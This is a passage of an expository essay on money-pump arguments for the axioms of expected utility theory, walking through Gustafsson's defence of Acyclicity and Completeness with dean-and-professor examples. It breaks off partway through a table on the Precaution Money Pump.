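# Money-pump arguments for the axioms of expected utility: what they justify and where the content lies

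## The expected utility theorem and the arguments offered for its axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under risk. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest weighted sum. The theory's best-known foundation is a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It states that people whose preferences satisfy four conditions, the axioms, choose as if they were doing this calculation. The theorem doesn't explain why anyone's preferences should satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide a reason by showing that someone who violates an axiom would, in some possible series of trades, pay for something they could have kept for free.

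### Prospects and preferences

The theory deals with preferences over prospects. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, starts from final outcomes, which are descriptions of the world detailed enough to include everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. For example, a raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning a bicycle, and otherwise nothing, is a prospect. A cup of tea that is certain to arrive is a sure prospect, meaning one with only one possible outcome. XpY denotes the prospect that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. Since a prospect is only a distribution over final outcomes, a lottery whose prize is a ticket in a second lottery is the same prospect as a single lottery with the same overall chances of the same final outcomes.

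The basic relation is weak preference, and the other three follow from it by definition.

| Relation | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak preference, X ⪰ Y | The agent likes X at least as much as Y | A traveller who would never mind getting the train instead of the bus |
| Strict preference, X ≻ Y | X ⪰ Y, and not Y ⪰ X | A passenger who wants the aisle seat rather than the middle one |
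| Indifference, X ~ Y | X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ X | A shopper choosing between two ten-dollar notes |
| Preferential gap, X ∥ Y | Neither X ⪰ Y nor Y ⪰ X | A young man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country |

The last example is Jean-Paul Sartre's. His young man and the shopper may look alike from the outside, since neither has a strict preference and either might pick arbitrarily. They differ in how they respond to a small change in one of the options. A prospect is sweetened (X+) if it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise unchanged, and soured (X−) if it is certainly worse in one such respect and otherwise unchanged. If a dollar is added to one of the notes, the shopper prefers that note, and if a dollar is taken away, the shopper prefers the other. The young man is as torn as before when he is offered a dollar to stay at home. Any sweetening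 or souring turns indifference into a strict preference, while a preferential gap remains after at least some of them.

Gustafsson treats this insensitivity as part of what he means by a gap, with good reason. Without some further difference between gaps and indifference, relabelling every indifference as a gap in preferences that fit expected utility theory would make the agent no easier to exploit, and an axiom forbidding gaps would have no practical content. He also separates gaps from mere inexperience. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them, so a diner who has not yet opened the dessert menu may still have preferences among the desserts. The diner has a gap between two desserts only if, after comparing them, the diner would rank neither at least as high as the other.

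### The theorem and its axioms

The version of the theorem that matters for money pumps covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Write p_X(o) for the probability of outcome o in prospect X. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms below if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that for all prospects X and Y:

X ⪰ Y if and only if Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o)

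where both sums run over all the outcomes. The axioms, for all prospects X, Y and Z, are these.

- Completeness: X ⪰ Y or Y ⪰ X. Of any two prospects, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other, so there are no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z, then X ⪰ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
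- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo also prefers a coin flip between Rome and a new bicycle to a coin flip between Oslo and the same bicycle.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. Suppose that someone prefers a fortnight's holiday to a weekend away, and a weekend away to a broken leg. Then some risk of the broken leg is small enough to be worth running for the fortnight, and some chance of the fortnight is too small to justify giving up the weekend.

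Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom, which has since become one of the most heavily criticised axioms of expected utility. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Jacob Marschak, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Norman Dalkey recognised its importance in the late 1940s, and it first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Marschak and by Nash. Fishburn and Wakker report that its absence from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book caused great confusion, which Edmond Malinvaud cleared up in 1952.

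### Reading a utility function off choices

At the start of the twentieth century, many economists doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. The textbook chapter *Preference* describes the challenge from ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto. If you choose tea over coffee, your choice shows that you rank tea higher, but not whether tea is worth twice as much to you or only slightly more. Lotteries answer this challenge because they let an agent trade the size of a benefit against the chance of getting it.

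Suppose someone with a free Saturday prefers a concert to a walk, a walk to the cinema, and the cinema to housework. We can set the utility of the concert at 1 and that of housework at 0. If this person finds a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of housework exactly as good as a walk for certain, the walk has utility 0.7. If a 40% chance of the concert, with housework otherwise, is exactly as good as the cinema, the cinema has utility 0.4. Continuity, with help from the other axioms, guarantees that such break-even chances exist.

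These few answers also determine the person's choices between other lotteries. Suppose one coin flip gives either a walk or the cinema, and another gives either the concert or housework. The walk is equivalent to a 70% chance of the concert and otherwise housework, and the cinema to a 40% chance. The first coin flip is therefore as good as a lottery with a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of the concert and otherwise housework. The second offers a 0.5 chance of the concert. A larger chance of the better outcome is preferable, so the person takes the first. Given the other axioms, Independence justifies both replacing the walk and the cinema with their equivalents and preferring the larger chance.

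Other numbers would work as well as 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying them all by 100 and adding 20 gives a scale (120, 90, 60, 20) that ranks every lottery in the same way. The ratios between differences stay the same, so the step from cinema to walk is as large as the step from walk to concert on both scales.

People need not have such a utility function in mind when they choose, and it does not commit them to maximising money. A person who would rather have $40 for certain than a coin flip between $100 and nothing breaks none of the axioms. For that person, the utility of $40 is more than halfway from the utility of nothing to the utility of $100.

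### What the theorem leaves out

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the expectation of some utility function represents them. Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No function can represent these preferences, since it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Suppose that someone else has a preferential gap between two careers. No function can represent that either, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. The theorem entails that neither person maximises expected utility, but not that either is irrational or exploitable.

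By the theorem, the demand to satisfy the axioms is the same as the demand to maximise expected utility. Saying that people should satisfy the axioms because they will then maximise expected utility therefore assumes what it is meant to justify, so a separate argument is needed.

One option is to defend the axioms directly, as conditions on what it is to choose rationally. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, did this for rankings without lotteries. They hoped to state necessary formal conditions for rational choice, as logic does for rational belief. They allowed that it may make no sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, but said that in that case the two do not belong in the same set of alternatives, and the axiom covers only alternatives within a set. This makes comparability easy to accept, but also much weaker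 than the Completeness axiom the theorem needs, which covers every pair of prospects.

They had a sharper argument against cyclic preferences. They proposed that a choice is rational only if the agent prefers no other available alternative to the one chosen. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot choose rationally among the three, because for each one there is another that the agent prefers. They then added a story, which is the part people remember.

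### The professor and the dean

Mr. S. may become a full professor at $5,000 a year (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B, because the extra prestige outweighs the small loss of salary, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is then large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

In the original, a "cynical department head" exploits this by letting Mr. S. exchange the assistant professorship for the associate professorship for a small payment, and then the associate professorship for the full professorship for another $25. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, and that he can arrange that exchange too. Davidson and colleagues stop there, before a third payment is made. They credit the idea to Norman Dalkey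 of the Rand Corporation, who also helped to identify Independence.

Gustafsson retells the story with a dean and completes the cycle of trades. The professor starts with contract A and pays $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offers. Gustafsson thinks it is not clear that the 1955 paper was meant to show that Mr. S. would pay for what he could have kept. On another reading, it was meant only to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years later.

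A story about a gullible professor is not yet an argument about rationality. Gustafsson says what has to be added. A money-pump argument for some requirement describes a possible situation and tries to show that agents who violate the requirement, but who are otherwise rational, would come out of it having paid for a thing that was theirs to keep at no cost, despite knowing beforehand which decisions they would face. Each qualification matters. The agents must be otherwise rational, or the loss might be due to some other fault. A possible situation is enough, so it is no answer that deans seldom behave like this. The agents must also know what is coming, since losing to somebody with better information need not be a sign of irrationality. (This last condition already causes trouble for the dean, because a professor who foresaw all three offers could decline one of them; pumps that survive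 such foresight need a more careful design.)

A money pump does not have to involve money. It only has to leave the agent with A−, a soured version of the A it started with, and the loss can be of time, comfort or anything else the agent would rather keep. An agent who did not care about money would not be irrational to give it away.

### Dutch books

The Dutch book argument is closely related to money pumps but concerns degrees of belief. It goes back to work by Frank Ramsey, published in 1931, and by Bruno de Finetti in the same decade. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not, and will pay up to a bet's payout multiplied by their confidence of winning. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.20 to receive $1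 whatever the weather.

In a Dutch book, the loss comes from beliefs that violate the laws of probability. The bettor's preferences may be in order, and the argument relies on the bettor valuing bets in a regular way. The professor, by contrast, loses $60 because of his preferences. There is no uncertainty about what any of the contracts contains, and his degrees of belief may be impeccable. Gustafsson counts Dutch books as money-pump arguments for a different requirement, and people often use the two names interchangeably in conversation. That is harmless until somebody cites a Dutch book theorem in support of Completeness or Transitivity, which is a mistake because the theorem constrains beliefs, while the four axioms constrain preferences.

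### Two conclusions from the same pumps

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that preferences that violate an axiom are irrational. Gustafsson argues this for one axiom at a time. Other writers, many of them concerned with advanced artificial intelligence, use money pumps to predict that sufficiently capable agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because such agents will not leave themselves open to money pumps. Some of these writers say that "coherence theorems" establish this, though others dispute whether any theorem deserves the name.

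The claim that violating an axiom is irrational is separate from the prediction that an agent who violates one will not last. A capable agent might keep an irrational preference forever if nobody exploited it, and competition might strip an agent of preferences that were never irrational. But both claims draw on the same representation theorem, the same four axioms, and the same assumptions about how an agent reasons through a series of offers. Which of these justifies the claims?

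## Building a money pump against cyclic preferences

Mr. S. prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. These cyclic preferences violate Acyclicity, the requirement that if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁. Acyclicity isn't one of the four axioms, but it follows from Transitivity, and Gustafsson begins his defence of the axioms by arguing for it. His later money pumps reuse most of that argument's premises.

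Cycles can come from ordinary ways of comparing things. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) recounts an example in which someone compares three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. Between any two boxes, they can see a difference in only one colour, because the other shades are too close to tell apart. The second box has a nicer blue ball than the first, the third has a nicer green ball than the second, and the first has a nicer red ball than the third. Preferring whatever is better in one respect and no worse in any other seems sensible, but here it produces a cycle, so the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational needs an argument.

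### Three trades and one payment

Suppose that the dean charges only $1 in total, and write A− for the full professorship with $1 less. The pump works only if Mr. S. prefers A− to B. Gustafsson derives this from a principle that he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so still prefers some slightly soured version of X to Y. (Without the principle, Mr. S. could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for what he prefers.) Someone who cares only about whole cents may have no smaller payment to make, but an exploiter could then charge a small chance of losing a cent. Since Mr. S. prefers C to A, he presumably also prefers C to A with a dollar less. His preferences are then:

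A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and C ≻ A−

In the standard pump, Mr. S. starts with A and the dean makes up to three offers. A refusal ends the trading.

1. Exchange A for C.
2. Exchange C for B.
3. Exchange B for A, at a cost of $1.

If Mr. S. chooses myopically, judging each trade as though it were the only choice he would ever make, he accepts all three, because each gives him something he prefers to what he has. He ends up with A−, although he could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

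Mr. S. can still end up paying if he makes a plan without asking whether he will keep to it. Suppose that he considers everything he could end up with (A, A−, B and C) and sets out towards an acceptable option. He can't choose one that he likes at least as well as every other, since for each option there is another that he prefers. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, on which an option is unacceptable only if some other option beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rules out A−, because A beats both A− and B, and B is the only option that A− beats. The other three remain acceptable, so Mr. S. may aim for B and make the first two trades. The dean then offers him A− in exchange for B. Mr. S. accepts and pays, because he prefers A− to B and can no longer get A for free.

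### A professor who foresees the offers

The loss counts against Mr. S.'s preferences only if the dean has no information that Mr. S. lacks. Mr. S. must therefore know every offer the dean will make and under what conditions.

But Mr. S. can use this knowledge. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who foresees the later trades may reject an offer and so stop the pump. The usual way to make this objection precise is backward induction, in which an agent first predicts his last choice and then uses that prediction to make the earlier ones. A dieter reasons this way when he leaves the biscuits in the shop because he knows he would finish the packet tonight.

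Mr. S. reasons backward from the third offer, where he would choose A− over B. At the second offer, accepting would lead to A−, while refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C, so he would refuse. At the first offer, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves him with A, so he accepts. He makes one trade, which he wanted, and pays the dean nothing.

The prediction about the third offer rests on the assumption that only the options still open to Mr. S. matter at that point. He doesn't turn down A− on the ground that he could once have had A for free. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and people who think an agent may stick to an earlier plan reject it.

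For several years, backward induction seemed to stop the money pump. Edward McClennen argued that it does in 1990, as did Rabinowicz in 1995. In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz discovered a pump that backward induction doesn't stop.

### A dean who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz's exploiter, the dean, is persistent. In each of three rounds, the dean offers Mr. S. the next trade in the cycle, which is C if he holds A, B if he holds C, and A− if he holds B. If Mr. S. refuses an offer before the last round, the dean repeats it in the next. The table shows the problem worked through from the last round to the first.

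| Round | Mr. S. holds | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | His choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | B | A− | B | Accept |
| Third | C | B | C | Accept |
| Third | A | C | A | Accept |
| Second | C | A− | B | Accept |
| Second | A | B | C | Accept |
| First | A | A− | B | Accept |

Mr. S. makes all three trades and ends up with A−, even though he foresees the whole sequence. In the standard pump, foresight would let him stop at C by refusing the second offer. In this one, a refusal only brings another offer, which he knows he would accept.

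The weakness is in the last row. To compare accepting with refusing in the first round, Mr. S. has to predict what he would do after refusing. But backward induction implies that refusing would be irrational, so if he found himself in the second round still holding A, he would have evidence that he doesn't always choose rationally. He might then reasonably expect to make further mistakes, and it is unclear why he should predict that he would choose well from then on.

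Rabinowicz thought this problem didn't affect his pump, because only the final choice could come after a mistake, and a final choice doesn't depend on any predictions. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that the second-round choice after an initial refusal also comes after a mistake. Rabinowicz also argued that, in a short series of trades, an agent who starts out firmly convinced of his own rationality can explain one lapse as an isolated error. Dougherty answers that many agents have no such conviction, and that an agent still holding A in the third round would have to explain two lapses in a row as isolated errors, which would be quite a coincidence.

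Gustafsson shows that an agent's doubts about his own rationality can also be consistent. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first trade, he would foolishly turn down the next two and finish with C, but that if he refused it, he would choose well and finish with B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse, and he then gets B and pays nothing. Accepting would therefore be irrational, so the foolish choices he predicts would come only after he had already acted irrationally. To exclude these expectations, the argument must assume that rationality requires Mr. S. to keep trusting his own rationality even after he has violated it. Gustafsson finds this requirement implausible, and I think most readers will agree.

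### Paying before anything happens

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the weakness by reversing the order of the offers and ending the trading when Mr. S. accepts an offer rather than when he refuses one. In their Upfront Money Pump, he starts with A and faces at most three choices, or nodes.

- Node 1: pay $1 and keep A, which gives him A−, or continue.
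- Node 2: exchange A for B, or continue.
- Node 3: exchange A for C, or keep A.

If he declines every offer, he keeps A for free. But at node 3 he would take C, which he prefers to A. Declining at node 2 would therefore lead to C, so he would take B, which he prefers to C. Declining at node 1 would then lead to B, and he prefers A− to B. So he pays the dollar at node 1, and the dean makes no further offers.

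In the first offer, Mr. S. pays the dean a dollar not to give him the opportunity to swap his full professorship for an associate professorship. He knows that if he kept the dollar, he would soon freely choose to make that swap. The offer looks absurd if we overlook this, since the dean then seems to be asking for a dollar in return for nothing.

At every node, if Mr. S. makes the choice that backward induction recommends, he faces no further choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating. In these problems, a proof by contradiction can support the recommended choices by assuming only that Mr. S. stays rational, and keeps trusting his rationality, at the nodes he can reach without having acted irrationally. It doesn't need to assume that he trusts himself after acting irrationally.

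Suppose that Mr. S. could rationally continue at both node 1 and node 2. Then he could reach node 3 without a mistake, and at node 2 he would correctly expect to take C there. But he prefers B to C, so continuing at node 2 would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose only that continuing at node 1 is rational. Then continuing at node 2 must be irrational, and Mr. S., having made no mistake so far, would take B there. He would expect this at node 1, and he prefers A− to B, so continuing at node 1 is irrational after all. Rationality therefore requires him to pay at node 1.

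With repeated offers, the same kind of proof fails at its last step, which must show that accepting the first trade leads to A−. That depends on what Mr. S. would do afterwards. If accepting might itself be irrational, we can't say what he would do next, and he might finish with C. The upfront version needs no such prediction, because paying the dollar gives him A− whatever he thinks about his later conduct.

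A sceptic might wonder whether paying and refusing could both be irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that we can consistently suppose that paying is rational, and that it obviously is if Mr. S. expects to end up with B unless he pays.

Another objection is that Mr. S. will pay, but that paying doesn't show he is irrational. At node 1, he can't make his later self turn down B and C, so the free A isn't really available to him, and A− is the best he can secure. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given the preferences, but his criticism is of the preferences themselves. Mr. S. would get the free A if he declined three times, and only his cyclic preferences prevent him from counting on doing so. Others say that Mr. S. could just change his mind about the three posts. Gustafsson similarly replies that if Mr. S. has to give up the cycle to avoid the loss, the argument has succeeded.

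### Longer cycles and larger sums

The upfront pump works for a cycle of any length. Suppose an agent prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, but prefers Aₙ to A₁. The agent starts with A₁. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A₁ for a small payment, then offers to swap it for A₂, then A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. At the last node, the agent would take Aₙ rather than keep A₁. One node earlier, the agent would therefore take Aₙ₋₁ rather than end up with Aₙ. The same reasoning applies at each earlier node, so the agent pays at the first one.

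Long cycles are easy to construct. Rabinowicz describes an agent who compares a hundred options in a hundred respects and prefers whichever of two options is better in more respects. He arranges the options in a circle so that each is better than the next in 99 of the 100 respects, which gives the agent a cycle of a hundred steps. The definition of strict preference already rules out cycles of one or two steps, so they need no money pump. If X ≻ Y, then Y is not at least as preferred as X, so Y ≻ X is false.

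The loss can also be much larger than a dollar. Assume that Mr. S.'s three preferences are robust enough that he would pay one cent more for the better option of each pair, however much he was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz begin by offering him A for $1,000,000.02. If he declines, the next offer is B at $1,000,000.01, then C at $1,000,000.00, then A at $999,999.99, and so on, one cent at a time, until he could keep A for free. He prefers each offer to the one after it, so he accepts the first. The scheme requires roughly a hundred million offers to be available, so nobody will ever run it. But it answers the objection that a money pump only ever costs its victim a trivial amount. For Gustafsson, the size of the loss makes no difference to the argument, because paying anything at all for what one could have kept for free is enough.

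### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty tried to do without predictions altogether. Jones prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, and she has a pint of each. A seller announces that he will offer her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and then a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. Whatever Jones does about the other two trades, accepting the first leaves her with one more pint of strawberry, one less pint of vanilla and slightly less money, which she prefers. The same reasoning applies to each of the other two. If she accepts all three, she has one pint of each flavour again and less money.

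This is dominance reasoning, which recommends an option that is better whatever else happens. Jones doesn't need to trust her future rationality, but the argument depends on two other assumptions. Her preferences between flavours must stay the same however much of each she already has. Dougherty admits that his pump doesn't work against someone who has cyclic preferences over single pints but not over larger stocks, and he finds this unsatisfying. It doesn't work against Mr. S. either, since he will hold only one post. Jones's choices must also have no causal effect on one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse.

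Dougherty thinks this independence holds if Jones's choices leave her preferences unchanged and she always chooses on the basis of her preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that an irrational Jones might turn down a trade just because she preferred to accept it. Dougherty regarded his pump as a complement to the one with repeated offers. The upfront pump has since made it less necessary, though his pump may still appeal to readers who distrust every form of backward induction.

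John Cantwell's alternative shows why it matters what an agent starts with. Mr. S. first picks one of three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. Whichever pair he picks, he will then take the soured option, though he could have had the same post for free by picking a different pair and choosing differently within it. But he started with A, so if he ends up with C−, he has a post he prefers to his original one, and the dean has given up an assistant professorship to get a dollar. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation.

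### Refusing whatever could end badly

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defended cyclic preferences with a policy of self-regulation. As Gustafsson reports it, an agent following this policy avoids, where possible, any option that may lead, through rational choices, to an outcome he wouldn't pick if choosing directly among all the available outcomes. Mr. S. wouldn't pick A− directly, since A is available, so he refuses to pay at node 1 of the upfront pump and goes on to take B.

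Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction applies to self-regulators too. It shows that refusing at node 1 is irrational given Mr. S.'s preferences, and adopting a policy of refusing doesn't make it rational. Ahmed answers that self-regulators still avoid exploitation, even if the proof shows that they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because the question is whether rationality requires Acyclicity. Ahmed's point matters much more to anyone who predicts that capable agents will lose their cyclic preferences because others would exploit them, since an agent could follow his policy and keep its cyclic preferences without losing the dollar.

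Gustafsson also constructs a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop. Suppose Mr. S. has a ticket giving him an equal chance of A, B and C, and his preferences around the cycle are strong enough to survive a $2 charge. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave him alone for $1. If Mr. S. refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer an exchange for $2: C if he has drawn A, A if he has drawn B, or B if he has drawn C. Mr. S. would accept in every case. Refusing therefore gives him an equal chance of each post with $2 less, while paying now gives him the same chances with $1 less. He would pick neither if he could simply keep the original ticket for free. But these are the only results he can reach, and self-regulation can't rule out both, so he pays the $1.

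This pump requires Mr. S. to compare tickets by the chances they give him of each outcome. If he compared them draw by draw, he would judge differently, because whatever he draws, he prefers what the $2 exchange would give him instead. Gustafsson treats this conflict as another reason to reject such preferences. Someone who compared tickets draw by draw would presumably refuse the dean's first offer, and would then have the same chances of the same three posts as at the start, with $2 less.

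### The premises

The argument for Acyclicity uses six premises, and the pumps for the axioms draw on the same stock.

- The Principle of Unexploitability: someone who knows what decisions he faces, and who could keep X by walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, doesn't follow a plan that leaves him with a less preferred, soured version of X.
- Backward induction: an agent predicts his later choices and takes them into account in his earlier ones, at least at nodes that he can reach without having acted irrationally.
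- Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: a strict preference is always worth some payment, however small.
- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.
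- The possibility of the set-up: someone with the preferences in question could actually face the series of offers.

Preferential Invulnerability is based on the idea that rationality can't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter. Not everyone accepts that exploitability implies irrationality, and Rabinowicz doubted it even as he presented his new pump.

The assumption that the pump can be set up is not trivial. In an example of John Broome's, someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He may say that these preferences contain no cycle, because staying at home when the alternative is Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Only the second is cowardly. If he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when the alternative is Rome, his preferences do form a cycle.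 But no one could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative to staying at home. The pump therefore seems impossible.

Gustafsson replies that the traveller may rationally care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. We should therefore describe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, and someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering. This reply assumes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He doesn't include this principle in his list of premises, but without some such limit, an agent could redescribe the outcomes until no sequence of choices violated Acyclicity.

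Completeness is not on the list either. In the upfront pump, Mr. S. compares A− with B, B with C, and C with A, and has a strict preference each time. He need not be able to compare any of these posts with a job in another city. The pump therefore works against agents who have preferential gaps elsewhere, but it gives them no reason to fill those gaps. Someone who could compare almost no options could easily satisfy Acyclicity.

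## Testing the case for Completeness

Completeness forbids preferential gaps, and it is harder to build a money pump against someone with gaps than against someone with cyclic preferences. The dean could count on Mr. S. to accept each trade because Mr. S. preferred what he was getting. Someone with a gap between two options prefers neither, so they might refuse to trade one for the other.

Suppose Mr. S. has a colleague, Ms. T., who holds a research post (A). The dean could move her to a teaching post (B) at the same salary. She has compared the two carefully, and she neither prefers one post to the other nor is indifferent between them.

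### Why having to choose is not enough

A quick argument suggests that Ms. T. is indifferent between the posts rather than having a preferential gap. If the dean makes her choose, she will take one or the other. If she would reliably choose research, she prefers research, and if she would reliably choose teaching, she prefers teaching. If she would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, she is indifferent. These seem to be the only possible patterns of choice, and none of them indicates a gap.

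Making one option slightly worse reveals such a pattern. If Ms. T. were indifferent between the research post (A) and teaching (B), she would always choose teaching over a research post that paid a dollar less (A−). If she has a gap instead, she may still choose either B or A−, although she would always choose A over A−. No utility function fits the choices of someone with a gap. Treating her arbitrary choices as ties gives u(A) = u(B) and u(A−) = u(B), so u(A) = u(A−), but her choice of A over A− requires u(A) > u(A−).

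*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) calls this pattern strong incompleteness. It argues that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over finitely many options if they are acyclic and never show this pattern.

Gaps can also arise between a sure thing and a lottery. Gustafsson recounts an example of Robert Aumann's in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the lottery if tea is likely. The preference need not switch at an exact probability, and over a range of probabilities the person may rank neither option at least as high as the other. Expected utility theory requires a precise break-even point, like the 70% chance of a concert that was exactly as good as a walk.

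Completeness doesn't require people to have ranked everything in advance. Gustafsson compares the agent to a pocket calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum. But Ms. T. has made the comparison and still has no ranking. We need an argument before we can call that irrational.

### A pump that permits the loss

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang described a pair of offers that could cost someone like Ms. T. money. Ms. T. knows about both in advance.

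- Node 1: keep A, or exchange it for B.
- Node 2: if she now has B, keep it, or exchange it for A−.

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may make the first exchange. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she may make the second. If she makes both, she has her old job back with a dollar less.

But she may also stop at B, in which case the dean has swapped one post for another and gained nothing. The pump is non-forcing, since her preferences permit every step towards the loss without requiring them all. Gustafsson considers such a pump implausible as a way to exploit anyone. In Peter Hammond's variation, Ms. T. first chooses between two branches. On one she then chooses between A− and B, and on the other between B− and A. Whichever branch she takes, she may end up with a soured post that she could have had at full pay on the other. The dean still can't be sure of a profit, because Ms. T. may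 also finish with A or B at full pay.

But if Ms. T. makes both exchanges in Chang's pump, she has paid for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson asks which of her two choices was the mistake. He assumes that if someone's beliefs and preferences are in order but a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in the series must be irrational. He calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition. He argues that nobody can choose a whole series at once, so a rule against the series would never stop anyone from completing it if every step were allowed.

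Given Decision-Tree Separability, the second exchange can't be the mistake, because A is no longer available by then and Ms. T. doesn't prefer B to A−. One could argue that the exchange is irrational because she should assume that her earlier choice was rational, and it was rational only if she now keeps B. Gustafsson replies that at node 2 she has no reason to care whether she chose well at node 1, because the free A is a sunk cost.

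So the first exchange, of A for B, must be the mistake. Gustafsson then adds the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, according to which the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. If the first exchange is irrational when Ms. T. goes on to take A−, it is also irrational when she stops at B.

He concludes that rationality requires a kind of caution he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose someone can have X now or move on to a choice between X− and Y, where X− is a souring of X and they don't prefer Y to X−. They must take X now. Moving on might leave them worse off, and it can't get them anything they prefer to X.

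Rabinowicz has offered a counterexample to the claim that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Ms. T. is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts teaching on top, with B above A above A−, and the other puts research on top, with A above A− above B. Exchanging A for B is right on the first ranking, and exchanging B for A− is right on the second. But making both exchanges is wrong on either ranking, because both put A above A−. Gustafsson objects that Ms. T. must be ignoring the second offer when she accepts the first. Rabinowicz suggested that she might instead be wrongly confident that she would stop at B. Gustafsson then relies on his point that a ban on the series, but on no single choice in it, would never guide her at any moment.

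### A pump that exploits caution

A cautious Ms. T. keeps A in Chang's pump and loses nothing. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump turns her caution against her. It uses two more soured options, the research post with $2 less (A−−) and the teaching post with $1 less (B−). Her preferences must be:

A ≻ A− ≻ A−− ∥ B ≻ B− ∥ A, with A ∥ B and A− ∥ B

By definition, a gap persists under at least some souring of one of the two options. To extend this to both options, Gustafsson assumes that rationality requires Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. For example, if a small cut to the research salary doesn't settle Ms. T.'s choice, some small cut to the teaching salary shouldn't settle it either.

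Symmetry could fail for someone who can't compare existing with never existing, because never existing presumably has no slightly worse version. Gustafsson avoids this case by restricting expected utility theory to prospects whose outcomes could result from some choice the agent might face.

Ms. T. starts with A, and the dean makes up to four offers. If she accepts one, the trading ends.

| Node | The dean's offer | Accepting gives | Declining leads to | What rationality requires, given caution |
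| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pay $1 to keep the research post | A− | Node 2 | Accept |
| 2 | Pay $2 to keep the research post | A−− | Node 3 | Neither choice in particular |
| 3 | Move to the teaching post | B | Node 4 | Accept |
| 4 | Move to the teaching post and pay $1 | B− | A | Neither choice in particular |

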